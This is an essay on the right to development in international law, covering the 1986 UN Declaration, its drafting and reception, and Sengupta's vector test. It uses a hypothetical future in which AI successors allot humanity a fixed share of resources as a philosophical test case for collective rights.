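# The Right to Development in International Law as a Model for Humanity's Claim Against AI Successors

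## Why compare humanity facing AI with peoples claiming a right to development?

The United Nations General Assembly proclaimed the right to development as a human right in its *Declaration on the Right to Development* on 4 December 1986. The declaration says that "every human person and all peoples" may take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. States and scholars still dispute what the right contains and what legal force it has. In an introductory note on the UN's legal website, also titled *Declaration on the Right to Development*, Subedi finds divisions within the global North and within the South as well as between them.

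In *The right to development* (Global Issues, 2026), UN News explains the right by comparing two children born in the same year. One grows up in a country with working schools, fair elections and a lively economy, the other in a country wrecked by war, poverty or corruption. Neither chose these circumstances, but the first will probably live decades longer, earn far more and have a real say in the decisions that shape their life. According to the article, the UN regards this gap as a violation of the right to development.

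Could humanity as a whole hold a claim like the right to development if AI systems one day surpassed humans and came to control most resources? No lawyer or philosopher appears to have fully worked out the comparison. The legal part rests on texts and decisions that anyone can check, but nearly everything about AI is inferred by analogy.

### A secure share that never grows

Suppose that AI systems someday run almost all industry, research and administration, and hold nearly all the energy and raw materials within reach. Over several decades, and without any conquest, people and governments handed over one task after another because the machines did each one better, and ownership followed. The AI systems bear humans no ill will. They have set aside a small share of energy for humans, say one hundred-thousandth of what the AI economy uses, and guaranteed it permanently. Ten billion people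 live well on that share. They have food, homes and better medicine than any hospital offers today, and they elect their own councils and run their own schools.

The share will never grow. In the third generation, some of these people want to found a city on another planet, and others want to run an experiment that needs ten times humanity's entire energy supply. Both groups ask for more and are refused, and the settlement contains no procedure for reopening the decision.

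Have these humans been wronged, and if so, which of their rights have the AI systems violated?

The rights a lawyer would turn to first give little help, because nobody has killed, starved or imprisoned the humans in the story, and their standard of living is more than adequate. International law also protects peoples as groups. The two International Covenants on human rights, binding treaties from 1966, share a first article (its text is in *Self-Determination*, a collection of materials on the subject) under which no people may "be deprived of its own means of subsistence". These humans still have theirs. If they have been wronged, the wrong must lie in the ceiling itself or in the fact that someone else set it.

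The arrangement in the story is a fixed reserve, a settlement that gives humanity a secure share of resources that can never grow. The alternative is open-ended development, in which humanity may keep improving its condition and choosing its direction, with no ceiling set by others. Even a thousand star systems would be a fixed reserve if humanity could never add another. Open-ended development would still have physical limits, such as the amount of reachable matter, but nobody imposes those limits, and they apply to the AI systems too.

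A fixed reserve also caps resources directly but welfare only indirectly. People can learn to do more with the same energy, so life inside the reserve might keep improving for a very long time. The case depends partly on whether, and how soon, a cap on resources becomes a cap on well-being.

Some readers of the story will think these humans are luckier than anyone now alive and ungrateful to complain. Others will think of a wildlife park. A good park owes its animals safety, food and room, and hardly anyone thinks it owes the elephants a chance to build something greater than what they have. But humans make plans that outlast their own lives and argue over where their societies should go, and a right that covered only safety and comfort would not protect their ability to do either.

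"AI successors" are possible future systems, none of which exist now, that would surpass humans and take over most decisions and resources. Some people who write about advanced AI think humanity will most likely keep a small permanent share, while others expect extinction or lasting human control. The UN's debates on AI and the right to development instead concern gaps between countries, with humans on both sides. Zhang (2026), in *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*, reports Secretary-General António Guterres's warning that AI could drive "exclusion and division". A month later, a Chinese diplomat, Sun Lei, asked for faster technology transfer to close the "artificial intelligence divide", according to Xinhua's *China calls for stronger global cooperation to advance right to development* (2026).

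### Why this right

Most human rights are claims that people hold against their own governments. The right to development is also a claim that the peoples of poorer countries hold against richer states. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) sorts states' obligations into three levels in its *Frequently Asked Questions on the Right to Development* (2016): what a state does at home, what it does that affects people beyond its borders, and what states do together, for instance through global partnerships. Zhang reports that at the UN's anniversary meeting in September 2026, a Burundian diplomat speaking for the African Group called the Declaration a blueprint for dealing with inequalities within and between developed and developing countries. The parties making such claims usually cannot enforce them.

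The humans in the reserve would be in the same position as poor countries, but much weaker. Poor countries have votes in the General Assembly, as well as minerals, workers and markets that richer countries want. Humans living beside AI successors might have nothing the successors needed. A model that depends on the weaker party's bargaining power would therefore apply poorly to humans, but one that depends on what the stronger party owes might still apply.

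The right also concerns progress. Many social rights set a minimum, such as enough to eat or a basic education, and a government can meet it and stop. Under the Declaration, states must aim at the "constant improvement" of everyone's well-being, a task no government can finish. This is the main reason to try the model on the fixed reserve, which far exceeds every such minimum. How literally to take "constant" is a separate and important question.

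As OHCHR explains the right to development, people are also entitled to free, active and meaningful participation in the development decisions that affect them. A foreign benefactor who raised a country's income every year but made all its decisions would not satisfy the right. In the story, the humans govern their schools and councils, but they had no part in deciding how large their share would be, a decision that shapes all their others.

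There are reasons to doubt the comparison. The diplomats who drafted the Declaration wrote for a world of states, in which every party was human. They also had in mind a gap that poorer states could hope to close, whereas humans might never catch up with AI successors, however fairly the AIs treated them. The right's weak record also weakens any analogy based on it. OHCHR, whose job includes promoting the right, concedes that its promise "has remained unfulfilled". Still, the dispute over the right is useful here, because states have spent forty years arguing about who owes what to whom across a large gap in power, and AI successors could raise many of the same objections.

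### Rights, duties and who holds them

If the humans in the reserve have a right to more, somebody owes it to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* calls this kind of right a claim and defines it by the matching duty: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The usual example is an employee, who has a right to her wages because her employer owes them to her. If AI systems kept humans comfortable out of kindness but owed them nothing, the humans would have welfare but no right to it.

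Some claims come from agreements, such as a worker's claim to wages, but others do not require one. A child has a claim against everyone not to be abused, whether or not they consented to that duty. So a claim against AI successors would not fail merely because they had signed no agreement.

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated claims from three other elements that people also call rights. A privilege to do something is the absence of a duty not to do it. A power is the ability to change one's own or another's rights and duties, as a captain does when ordering a sailor to scrub the deck. An immunity is protection from somebody else's power. The inhabitants of the fixed reserve would have no power over the terms, though they could have the other three elements: a claim that the AI systems leave the reserve alone, a privilege to use it as they please, and even an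 immunity, if the AI systems had bound themselves so that they could no longer shrink it.

Philosophers also distinguish negative rights, which entitle the holder to non-interference, from positive rights, which entitle the holder to some good or service. The would-be settlers in the story seem to ask only that no one stop them from leaving, which would be a negative right. But if AI systems already own the other planets, letting the settlers go there means giving something up, and the request starts to look like a claim to a positive right. Anyone who thinks the strong owe the weak only non-interference has to decide which kind of right the settlers are claiming.

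No law now places duties on AI successors, so a claim against them could only be moral, resting on moral reasons rather than on a society's laws. Such a claim could still be a reason to change the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, people who want the law to recognise a group's right must appeal to a moral right, because if group rights existed only by law, nobody could protest that the law had left one out.

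A collective right belongs to a group as a group, while an individual right belongs to each person separately. The right to use a university's library is individual, although only members of the university have it. Likewise, a right is not a right of humanity just because every human being holds it. The right to development is both individual and collective.

The interests of a group and of its members can diverge. Dam-de Jong (2013), in *International law and governance of natural resources in conflict and post-conflict situations*, illustrates this with the case of Ivan Kitok, a man of Sami descent in Sweden. Swedish law reserved reindeer herding for members of Sami villages, to protect their culture as an indigenous people, and let the community decide who was a member. Kitok's village did not accept him, so he could not herd reindeer for a living. The UN Human Rights Committee, which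 monitors one of the two Covenants, found in 1988 that Sweden had not violated his right to enjoy his culture, so the group's interest prevailed over one man's. The fixed reserve may present the reverse case, in which every person is well served but the group is deprived of something that no member could have enjoyed alone.

Collective rights in international law belong mostly to peoples. The law has no formal definition of a people, as Dam-de Jong notes. Experts convened by UNESCO in 1989 described a people as a group with common features such as history, language, culture, territory or economic life. They said the group must be more than an association of individuals, must see itself as a people or want others to see it as one, and must have institutions or other means of expressing this. A people need not be a state. Depending on the context, the word can cover the inhabitants of a colony,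 an indigenous people or the whole population of a country. Each of these is only a part of humanity, and whether humanity as a whole could count as a people is an open question.

The most important right that peoples hold is self-determination, by which they decide their political status and pursue their own economic, social and cultural development. This right matters even to someone who cares only about individuals. In *General Comment 12* (1984), the UN Human Rights Committee calls its realisation an essential condition for effectively guaranteeing individual human rights.

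### Declarations, treaties and courts

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It may also be called a "convention" or "covenant", among other names. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, a declaration sets out principles and may carry moral or political weight, but it is generally not binding, and states do not sign or ratify it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" deliberately, to show that they are announcing aspirations, not taking on obligations. A declaration's provisions may still become binding later as customary law, and the guide cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as an example. The 1986 Declaration is not binding in itself. A treaty on the right to development has been in preparation since 2018, according to allAfrica (2026),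 and its current text is the draft covenant.

Under the guide's definitions, only states and international organisations can conclude treaties, so a settlement between humanity and AI successors would not be a treaty under current law.

A duty-bearer is whoever must act, or refrain from acting, for a right to be respected. For the right to development, the duty-bearers are primarily states. OHCHR extends the duties to the international community and to everyone whose acts or omissions affect human rights, which is broad enough to include an AI system. Its argument for including private companies is narrower. The Declaration does not mention companies, so OHCHR infers that they share the responsibility for development that the Declaration places on all human beings. That argument would not cover AI successors, because they would be neither states nor human beings.

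The last issue is whether the right is justiciable, meaning that a court or similar body can find, on the basis of a legal obligation, that someone has violated it. OHCHR explains that the Declaration alone gives nobody grounds to sue, although courts may be able to rule on the parts of the right that binding law repeats. A right can exist without being justiciable, but its holder then has to depend on persuasion, pressure or the other side's good faith. For the humans in the reserve, the only court with authority over the AI systems would be one that the AI systems had agreed to obey. States similarly choose whether to accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which they do by making a declaration.

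## How did the 1986 Declaration come about, and what does it say?

In the fixed reserve, AI systems look after humans and decide how much they may have. Some colonial powers once described their role in similar terms. After the First World War, the League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, placed the defeated powers' former colonies under the administration of other states. Article 22 of its Covenant dealt with the development of the people living there. Subedi, in the United Nations introductory note, traces the international aim of reducing poverty back to the League. But under this system an outside administrator carried out development for a people, and governments did not proclaim a right to development until more than sixty years later.

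The UN Charter of 1945 came closer to a right to development. Article 55 commits the organisation to promoting higher living standards, full employment and economic and social progress, and in Article 56 the members pledge "to take joint and separate action" towards those ends. Neither article gives any person or people a right, or specifies how much a member must do.

### From decolonisation to a draft

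Most of the remaining colonies became independent over the next three decades. *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development* (Mussi, 2026) traces the right to the new governments' complaint that political independence had not brought economic independence. In 1962 the General Assembly passed a resolution on permanent sovereignty over natural resources, under which a state must use that sovereignty for "national development" and its people's well-being. Five years later Senegal's foreign minister urged a meeting of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, to denounce the old colonial compact and replace it with a new right.

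Subedi credits another Senegalese, the jurist Kéba M'Baye, with first proposing the right to development, in a 1972 lecture whose title called it a human right. This was a large step because governments normally bargain over aid and trade, and richer countries are free to refuse a poor country's request for better terms. If development is a human right, they can no longer treat granting that request as optional.

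The bargaining continued in 1974, when the General Assembly called for a New International Economic Order, a programme that included better prices for raw materials, more control over foreign companies and easier access to technology. It also adopted a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States. Villaroman (2025) dates the first articulation of the right to development to this period, when economic development was at the top of the international agenda while Western countries were championing individual rights.

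The two lines of argument met in the UN Commission on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council has since replaced. In 1977 several speakers there argued that the Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights implied a right to development. On 21 February that year the Commission recommended a study of "the international dimensions of the right to development as a human right" that would take account of the New International Economic Order. In doing so, it assumed that the right existed, although no UN declaration or treaty had yet proclaimed it. In 1979 the Commission stated outright that the right to development was a human right. It added that equality of opportunity for development belonged to nations as much as to the individuals within them, an idea repeated in the Declaration's preamble.

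The right to development first became binding law in Africa. Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty, says that "All peoples shall have the right to their economic, social and cultural development". This right is to be exercised "with due regard to their freedom and identity" and in equal enjoyment of the "common heritage of mankind", a legal term for things such as the deep seabed that no state may claim as its own. States have a duty, individually or collectively, to ensure that peoples can exercise the right. The article names peoples, not individuals, as holders of the right, and it omits political development, which the 1986 Declaration includes. Mussi says the African Charter is still the only treaty that recognises the right. Subedi also lists Article 37 of the Arab Charter on Human Rights, so it is safer to call the African Charter the first such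 treaty than the only one.

Also in 1981, the Commission set up a working group of 15 governmental experts to study the right and propose a text. They considered several kinds of instrument and chose a declaration. According to the procedural history that the United Nations publishes with Subedi's note, they held nine sessions up to December 1984 without finishing. At the two-week eighth session they worked through four paragraphs of the preamble, and at the ninth they returned to the same four. In 1985 the Commission stopped waiting for a finished text and sent the group's papers to the General Assembly.

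### Individuals, peoples and the compromise between them

According to Mussi, one of the most contentious issues in the drafting was who would hold the right. Northern states argued that all human rights, including this one, belong to individuals, while Southern states saw the right to development as collective by nature.

If only individuals hold the right, each person's claim runs mainly against their own government, and a poor country as a whole has no claim on a rich one. If only peoples hold it, somebody has to speak for the people, usually the government, which may be mistreating them. The drafters settled the matter by naming both holders, "every human person and all peoples", but they did not define what a people is.

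The compromise was in place by November 1985, when Yugoslavia introduced a draft in the Third Committee, which handles human rights for the General Assembly. The committee's report, *Alternative approaches and ways and means within the United Nations system* (UN General Assembly, 1985), reproduces the draft. The draft's definition of the right is the one the Assembly adopted a year later. The remaining disputes in the report concern resources and money.

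Yugoslavia's draft gave peoples "full sovereignty over all their natural wealth and resources" without qualification. The Netherlands co-sponsored an amendment to replace this with wording from the 1966 Covenants, under which peoples may dispose of their resources "without prejudice to any obligations arising out of international economic co-operation". Such obligations might include compensating a foreign mining company whose property a government has taken over. Pakistan wanted to add an article calling for more aid on easy terms, world food security, a solution to the debt burden, the removal of trade barriers and more scientific and technological cooperation. The committee did not vote on either amendment and postponed the matter for a year.

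In the final text, peoples have full sovereignty over their resources "subject to the relevant provisions of both International Covenants on Human Rights". This clause incorporates by reference the limits that the Dutch-backed amendment would have spelled out, and the text omits Pakistan's list.

### The vote of 4 December 1986

According to the UN General Assembly's *Provisional verbatim record of the 97th meeting* (1986), 146 states voted for the Declaration and one, the United States, voted against. Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom abstained. Opposition had softened since March 1985, when France, Japan, the Netherlands, West Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States voted in the Commission against a resolution that shared wording with the draft declaration (United Nations, 1985). Of those six, France and the Netherlands voted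 for the Declaration in 1986, and only the United States still voted against.

The United States, West Germany, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom did not explain their votes at the meeting. Their silence proves little, because the chair had just reminded delegations to explain a vote only once, either in committee or in the full Assembly.

Finland spoke for the four Nordic abstainers. They thought that human rights should above all protect people from abuse by state authorities, and they worried that making development a human right would weaken that protection. They rejected the phrase "human rights of peoples", which they considered vague and said had acquired unacceptable connotations in UN debates. They also rejected any suggestion that a country must reach a certain level of development, or wait for a new economic order, before its citizens could have their individual rights. The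 four were willing to go along with the Declaration as a whole if the Assembly first voted separately on four passages, including Article 1, which defines the right.

Norway voted yes, although its speech raised most of the same objections and matched Finland's almost word for word in places. Its delegate feared that governments would excuse violations by appealing to national sovereignty, national unity or threats of war, and hoped that the right would evolve to take account of this. France also voted yes. It accepted that human rights have both an individual and a collective side, but found the wording about peoples "clumsy and inelegant". The count of 146 to 1 overstates the agreement, because at least one government in the majority had reservations about as serious as those of the abstainers.

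Colombia's delegate was much happier, and said the Declaration had been adopted "virtually by consensus". He criticised a few countries that protested about human rights violations all over the world but would not recognise this right, perhaps to avoid any responsibility for what caused the violations.

Later in the same meeting, the Assembly voted on another resolution, titled "Right to development", which Pakistan had proposed. It passed by 133 to 11, with 12 abstentions. Seven of the states that voted against it (Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Portugal) had just voted for the Declaration. None of the seven explained the difference at the meeting. One likely reason is that Pakistan wanted specific commitments on aid, debt and trade, and the Declaration contained none. Legal force cannot have been the reason, since neither resolution was binding.

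### The preamble and the ten articles

The second paragraph of the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) describes development as a comprehensive economic, social, cultural and political process that aims at the "constant improvement" of well-being. This definition is broader than growth in national income.

Article 1 entitles individuals and peoples to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" development in which all human rights can be fully realised. The three verbs cover different things, since a population that lives entirely on payments from abroad may enjoy development without contributing to it. The article's second paragraph links the right to development with self-determination, and self-determination with sovereignty over natural resources.

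Article 2 makes the human person the "central subject of development". All human beings share responsibility for development and have duties to their community. The article also gives states "the right and the duty" to make national development policies. These must aim at constant improvement in the well-being of "the entire population and of all individuals", so a rising average is not enough if some people are no better off. The policies must also be based on people's active, free and meaningful participation and on a fair distribution of the benefits.

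The words "the right" in that passage give states a right in a human rights text. On Subedi's reading, they can mean that states hold rights as well as duties under the Declaration, and may even make claims against other states. The Nordic governments had objected to this on principle. But poorer states needed something like this for the right to development to work across borders, since an individual villager cannot negotiate with a foreign government.

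Articles 3 and 4 set out the duties between states. States have the primary responsibility for creating national and international conditions in which people can realise the right. They also have a duty to cooperate to bring about development and remove obstacles to it, and must take steps, individually and together, to formulate international development policies. The drafters used weaker language for the New International Economic Order, writing that states "should" promote it. Under Article 4, developing countries need "sustained action" to develop faster, and international cooperation is an essential complement to their own efforts.

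These articles are vague about who owes what. The Declaration mentions developing countries several times but never developed ones, and it contains no sums, deadlines or shares, so a rich state cannot tell from the text whether it has done enough.

Articles 5 to 7 reflect the politics of the time. They call on states to eliminate gross human rights violations resulting from apartheid, colonialism, foreign occupation and similar situations, to treat all human rights as indivisible, and to spend the money saved by disarmament on development.

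The Declaration covers equality both within and between countries. Within countries, Article 8 says each state must ensure the fair distribution of income and equality of opportunity for all in access to basic resources, education, health services, food, housing and employment. States should also ensure an active role for women and encourage popular participation. The Assembly addresses equality between countries in the last paragraph of the preamble, calling equality of opportunity for development "a prerogative both of nations and of individuals who make up nations". This was another of the four passages on which the Nordic governments had wanted a separate vote.

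A preamble helps readers interpret the articles but does not normally create duties itself, so equality between nations has a weaker footing than equality within them. Equal opportunity between nations is also a different standard from constant improvement, because a nation could grow a little richer every year while its neighbours pulled further ahead. The humans in the fixed reserve could be in that position for as long as they kept finding better uses for the same energy.

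Article 9 addresses part of the Nordic objection. Every aspect of the right must be read in the context of the whole, and nobody may use the Declaration to justify violating the rights in the Universal Declaration or the Covenants. The preamble similarly says that promoting some human rights "cannot justify the denial of other human rights". The text therefore gives no support to a government that jails its critics in the name of development. Article 10 calls for policies and laws to ensure the "full exercise and progressive enhancement" of the right, but the drafters created no court, complaints procedure or supervising committee to enforce the Declaration.

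### Vienna, and what a non-binding text can do

The United States continued to oppose the right for several years. In 1992, when governments included the right to development in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, the United States issued a separate statement opposing the idea of development as a right. A year later, at the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, it accepted a final declaration that included the right. Paragraph 10 of the Vienna Declaration describes the right to development as universal, inalienable and an integral part of fundamental human rights. Under the same paragraph, a lack of development does not excuse governments for restricting internationally recognised human rights, which gave the Nordic states much of the assurance they had wanted in 1986. Mussi connects the change to the end of the Cold War, which made agreement easier.

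American acceptance did not last in any strong sense. In the 2014 *Explanation of Vote* by the US delegation to the UN Human Rights Council, Ambassador Keith Harper spoke of "long-standing concerns about the notion of the right to development". The United States could take this position without breaching a legal obligation because neither the Vienna Declaration nor the 1986 Declaration is a treaty.

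Because the 1986 text is not binding, the "duty" to cooperate expresses only what the General Assembly thinks states ought to do. A government that voted yes in 1986 and halved its aid budget the next year would have broken no legal obligation under the Declaration. Marks (2020), in *The Human Right to Development*, finds that states tend to support the right in their speeches and neglect its basic precepts in their development work. Marks (2018), in *Development Ethics as Reflected in the Right to Development*, is harsher. Although he finds that the Declaration covers all the agreed ethical principles of development, he calls it inoperable because its implementation is "mired in 'political theatre'".

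The Declaration is not binding, but its wording is also a problem. A treaty with the same wording would leave a rich state just as unsure of what it owed. Subedi's list of the challenges ahead includes the related task of turning the Declaration's provisions into concrete obligations.

The Declaration has still had effects. It gave later negotiators agreed language, which governments used to reaffirm the right in the Millennium Declaration of 2000 and the Sustainable Development Goals of 2015. Subedi also sees some influence on the treaties on the rights of children and of people with disabilities, which contain provisions on international assistance. A right that states have proclaimed can also justify creating posts and institutions within the UN. Promoting the right has been part of the mandate of the UN human rights office since 1993. Mussi lists a working group set up in 1998, a special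 rapporteur (an independent expert who reports to the UN) in 2016 and an expert mechanism in 2019. None of these bodies can order a state to act, but they keep the subject on the agenda and produce guidance for governments that want it.

A declaration can also lead to a treaty. Mussi points out that several major human rights treaties followed General Assembly declarations on the same subjects. The interval was two years for racial discrimination (1963 to 1965), nine for torture, twelve for discrimination against women and thirty for the rights of the child. Forty years after the 1986 Declaration, the treaty on the right to development is still a draft.

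## What is it a right to?

The humans in the fixed reserve may have lost something that the right to development protects, depending on what the right entitles people to. Article 1 of the Declaration allows several answers. Diplomats, UN experts and scholars have read the right as a bundle of rights that people already hold, as a right to an outcome, as a right to a process, and as a guide to interpreting other rights.

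### Four readings

On the bundle reading, "right to development" is a collective name for the rights to food, education, free speech and so on. The United States, which has objected to the right, took this view in 1998, when its delegate told the UN Commission on Human Rights that the right was "a synthesis of many human rights" (Marks 2004). Supporters of the right have described it similarly; the economist Amartya Sen calls it "a conglomeration of a collection of claims" that runs from basic education to religious freedom (quoted in Villaroman 2011, *Rescuing a Troubled Concept*).

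Most of the components appear in binding treaties, which gives this reading a firm legal base. But it also means the right to development never gives anyone a new claim. The people in the fixed reserve would have to base their complaint on an older right, and self-determination is the only obvious candidate.

Kéba M'Baye, the Senegalese jurist and early advocate of the right, defined it by an outcome. *Normative Framework of RtD* (Felice 2020) quotes him as saying that individuals and peoples may "enjoy in just measure the goods and services" that a community produces through its members' solidarity. People can check such a claim against what they have received. But no government fully controls outcomes. A drought or a collapse in the price of copper can undo ten years of progress even when nobody has done anything wrong.

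A right to a process avoids this problem because a government controls its own conduct. Even when the harvest fails, it can publish its accounts, listen to the people affected by a project and treat ethnic groups alike. But a government could do all of this well for a generation without reducing hunger.

Most experts now say that the right covers both the process of development and its outcomes. Arjun Sengupta, an Indian economist, was the UN's first Independent Expert on the right to development, a post the Commission created in 1998. Sengupta (2004), in *The Human Right to Development*, argues that people can claim both as human rights. In his view, a country's people exercise the right together, but each person enjoys it individually. The Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, a UN advisory body, agrees that the process matters as much as the outcomes. Its chair, Bonny Ibhawoh,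 presented that conclusion to the Human Rights Council in September 2025, according to GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on the Right to Development* (2025), a summary by a Geneva human rights organisation. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had already held, in the Endorois case of 2009, that failing on either count violates the right.

On the fourth reading, the right is a framework for understanding other rights. Mussi sees some support for this in Article 9, which requires each aspect of the right to be read in the context of the whole. A judge deciding whether a hospital closure violated the right to health might use the right to development to ask whether the patients had any say. Desierto (2023) proposes similarly using the right to help interpret the word "development" in trade and investment treaties. A framework can influence many decisions,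 but nobody can violate it, so a people could never bring a claim based on the framework alone. Mussi notes that most scholars, and many General Assembly resolutions, treat the right to development as a standalone right.

### Sengupta's vector of rights

Sengupta gave the most precise version of the combined reading. In a 2002 article that Villaroman quotes, he defines the right to development as a right to a process that realizes all human rights, individually and together. The process must be participatory, non-discriminatory, accountable, transparent, and equitable in both how decisions are made and how the benefits of development are shared.

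The same year, in his fifth report to the UN, Sengupta insisted that the right was "not just an 'umbrella' right, or the sum of a set of rights". He described it as a vector, which in mathematics is an ordered list of numbers. Suppose that each number records how far a country's people enjoy one right, so that the whole list is (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ). The right to development advances from one year to the next only if no number falls and at least one rises:

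ΔRᵢ ≥ 0 for every right i, and ΔRⱼ > 0 for at least one right j.

Sengupta's test applies the idea of a Pareto improvement to rights. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Under Sengupta's test, at least one right must improve and none may get worse, so a large gain in one right cannot make up for a small loss in another.

Sengupta's account also includes economic growth. A country with a fixed budget can often pay for clinics only by cutting schools, and growth lets it improve both. Growth counts towards the right only if the country achieves it in a way that respects rights, so a boom built on forced labour would not qualify. In the fixed reserve, where the supply of energy never increases, improving one service without cutting another would depend entirely on better technology and organisation.

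An invented country shows how the test works. Its government tracks the percentages of people who have enough to eat, children who finish primary school, and arrested people who see a judge within 48 hours. It is choosing between two plans. Plan A pays for irrigation in the first year and for schools and courts in the second. Plan B moves smallholders off fertile land for large farms, which produce cheap food and bring in taxes for schools. In the second year of Plan B, the smallholders protest, and the police lock many of them up for weeks without a hearing.

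| | Enough to eat | Finish primary school | See a judge within 48 hours | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 60 | 80 | 210 |
| Plan A, year 1 | 72 | 60 | 80 | 212 |
| Plan A, year 2 | 73 | 63 | 81 | 217 |
| Plan B, year 1 | 78 | 68 | 80 | 226 |
| Plan B, year 2 | 85 | 75 | 74 | 234 |

Plan A passes Sengupta's test in both years, even though only one figure changes in the first. Plan B passes in the first year but fails in the second, whatever the weights, because the last indicator drops from 80 to 74. Plan B's total gain over the two years is 24 points, against 7 for Plan A. A planner who used a weighted average would choose Plan B unless prompt hearings carried more than about 63 per cent of the weight.

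The government could also pass the test with a revised Plan B that keeps the large farms but brings every arrested protester before a judge on time. This plan would deliver gains of 15 points each in food and schooling. The smallholders might still have a complaint about their land, which none of the three indicators measures. The test therefore gives a government a reason to look for a way to get the gains without the violation.

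Sengupta's report requires an improvement in at least one right "without violating any other", but a fall in an indicator is not always a violation. A flood that closes schools for three months lowers attendance, though the government may have done everything it could. Treating every fall as a failure would mean blaming governments for bad luck. To count only violations, somebody has to decide separately what a violation is, because the indicators don't measure that.

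National figures can also hide losses. Under Plan A the share of people with enough to eat rises to 73 per cent, but hunger might still have grown in one province. Article 2 of the Declaration refers to "all individuals", and Sengupta's demand for equity is meant to cover such cases. Separate figures for each region and group would reveal these losses, but adding indicators makes the test harder to pass. Suppose a country tracks 30 indicators, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of dipping in a given year. The chance that none of them dips is only about 21 per cent (0.95³⁰), so even a well-run country would fail in most years.

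In another respect the test is very easy to pass. Sengupta's condition requires improvement but sets no minimum rate, so a country that raised one indicator by a tenth of a point a year and kept the rest level would pass every time. The condition also cannot rank two plans that both pass, such as one that does more for food and another that does more for schools.

### Participation, fair distribution and self-determination

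Writers usually name three elements that development must include, however they interpret the right to development. Mussi lists them as participation, equality of development opportunity and self-determination.

The second is about fair distribution. Mussi takes Article 8 of the Declaration to require equal access to public services and a chance to earn a living through decent work. States must also address the inequalities that exclude some groups from development. A government that opened a university to everyone who passed the entrance exam would not have done enough if half the country's villages had no secondary school.

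Self-determination adds control over the direction of development and over natural resources. In the Declaration this is a right of peoples, and it can conflict with fair distribution. A people might freely choose low taxes and a small state, knowing that the gap between rich and poor will widen. The Declaration neither ranks the two elements nor explains how to reconcile them. Article 9 says only that all aspects of the right are indivisible and interdependent, so neither element can be ignored.

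The meaning of participation is the most contested. The Declaration requires it to be "active, free and meaningful", but as Mussi points out, it does not specify whether people must have the power to decide or need only be consulted. A government that wants to build a dam might hold hearings in forty villages, answer every objection in a published report, and then build the dam exactly as planned. The villagers would have participated if participation means being consulted, but not if it means having the power to decide.

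Mussi takes a middle position, that participation is meaningful only if it can influence the outcome. She finds the same position in a 2025 report by the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right. Ibhawoh similarly told the Human Rights Council that people affected by development policies must have "a meaningful say". This standard excludes hearings whose outcome officials have already decided, but it does not give the villagers a veto.

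One reason to hesitate over a veto is that forty villages could block a dam that would bring electricity to ten million people, who also have a right to development and whose participation matters too. But influence is hard to prove, because officials can always say that they considered the objections seriously and found them unconvincing, and an outsider has little way to tell whether this is true.

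The choice among these rights determines when the humans in the fixed reserve would have a complaint about how their share is set. AI systems could consult them patiently for fifty years and still set the share at one hundred-thousandth. If the humans had only a right to be consulted, they would have no complaint about that procedure. With a right to influence, they would have one if nothing they said could have changed the figure. With a right to decide, they would have one even if the AI systems had raised the figure after listening to them.

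### Criteria and indicators

UN officials saw early that the right would need to be measured in some way. According to Marks (2013), in *Realizing the Right to Development*, the Secretary-General mentioned indicators in a 1979 report, seven years before the General Assembly adopted the Declaration. In 1990 a UN consultation on the right stressed "the need for criteria or indicators for evaluating progress". Sengupta began more narrowly, choosing the rights to food, health and education for detailed study.

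The most ambitious attempt came from a task force of experts that worked under the UN's intergovernmental working group from 2004 to 2010. It proposed a few broad attributes of the right, criteria for each, and well over a hundred indicators of whether states were meeting those criteria. Governments discussed the criteria for several years without agreeing on a final version. In 2018 the Human Rights Council turned to drafting a treaty.

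Part of the trouble is technical, because participation is much harder to measure than child deaths or school places, which statisticians can count fairly reliably. Public hearings are easy to count, but a government that holds many of them may ignore everything it hears. Using that count as an indicator also settles the dispute over consultation without any argument, since a government gets full marks for consulting people.

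Politics probably mattered more. Indicators of national policy can embarrass the governments of poor countries, especially if donors use the scores to decide who receives aid, while indicators of trade barriers, debt terms and technology transfer can embarrass those of rich countries. Each side therefore had reason to want the other measured and to resist being measured itself.

The draft covenant has not solved the problem. Mussi finds that its provisions on the duty to cooperate rely on terms such as "equitable" and "open", and offer few objective criteria for judging whether a state has complied. When Marks called the Declaration inoperable in 2018, he also mentioned expert efforts to clarify its ten articles, so he does not blame a lack of expert work. In *The Right to Development* (2011), Ibhawoh, who later chaired the Expert Mechanism, records that critics had called the right "catastrophic"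 and a "total failure". He adds that even its proponents concede that decades of debate have produced little of practical use.

### Is the right too vague?

Jack Donnelly, an American political scientist, titled his 1985 article on the right to development "In Search of the Unicorn". Villaroman reports that Donnelly's central requirement for a real human right is that it place clear legal obligations on somebody. American diplomats complained for decades that the right was vague. In 1981 the US representative, Michael Novak, told the Commission that the concept of development was "itself in need of development". In 2003 another American delegate gave the lack of an internationally accepted definition as one reason for voting against a resolution on the right.

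The political theorist David Beetham argues, in a passage that Villaroman quotes, that the more aspects of development the right includes, the harder it becomes to say what would violate it or who is responsible. A wide definition "provides a convenient excuse for the evasion of responsibility". Beetham would narrow the right to a nation's or people's right to economic development. That would be much easier to apply, but a dictatorship with a fast-growing economy might then satisfy it completely.

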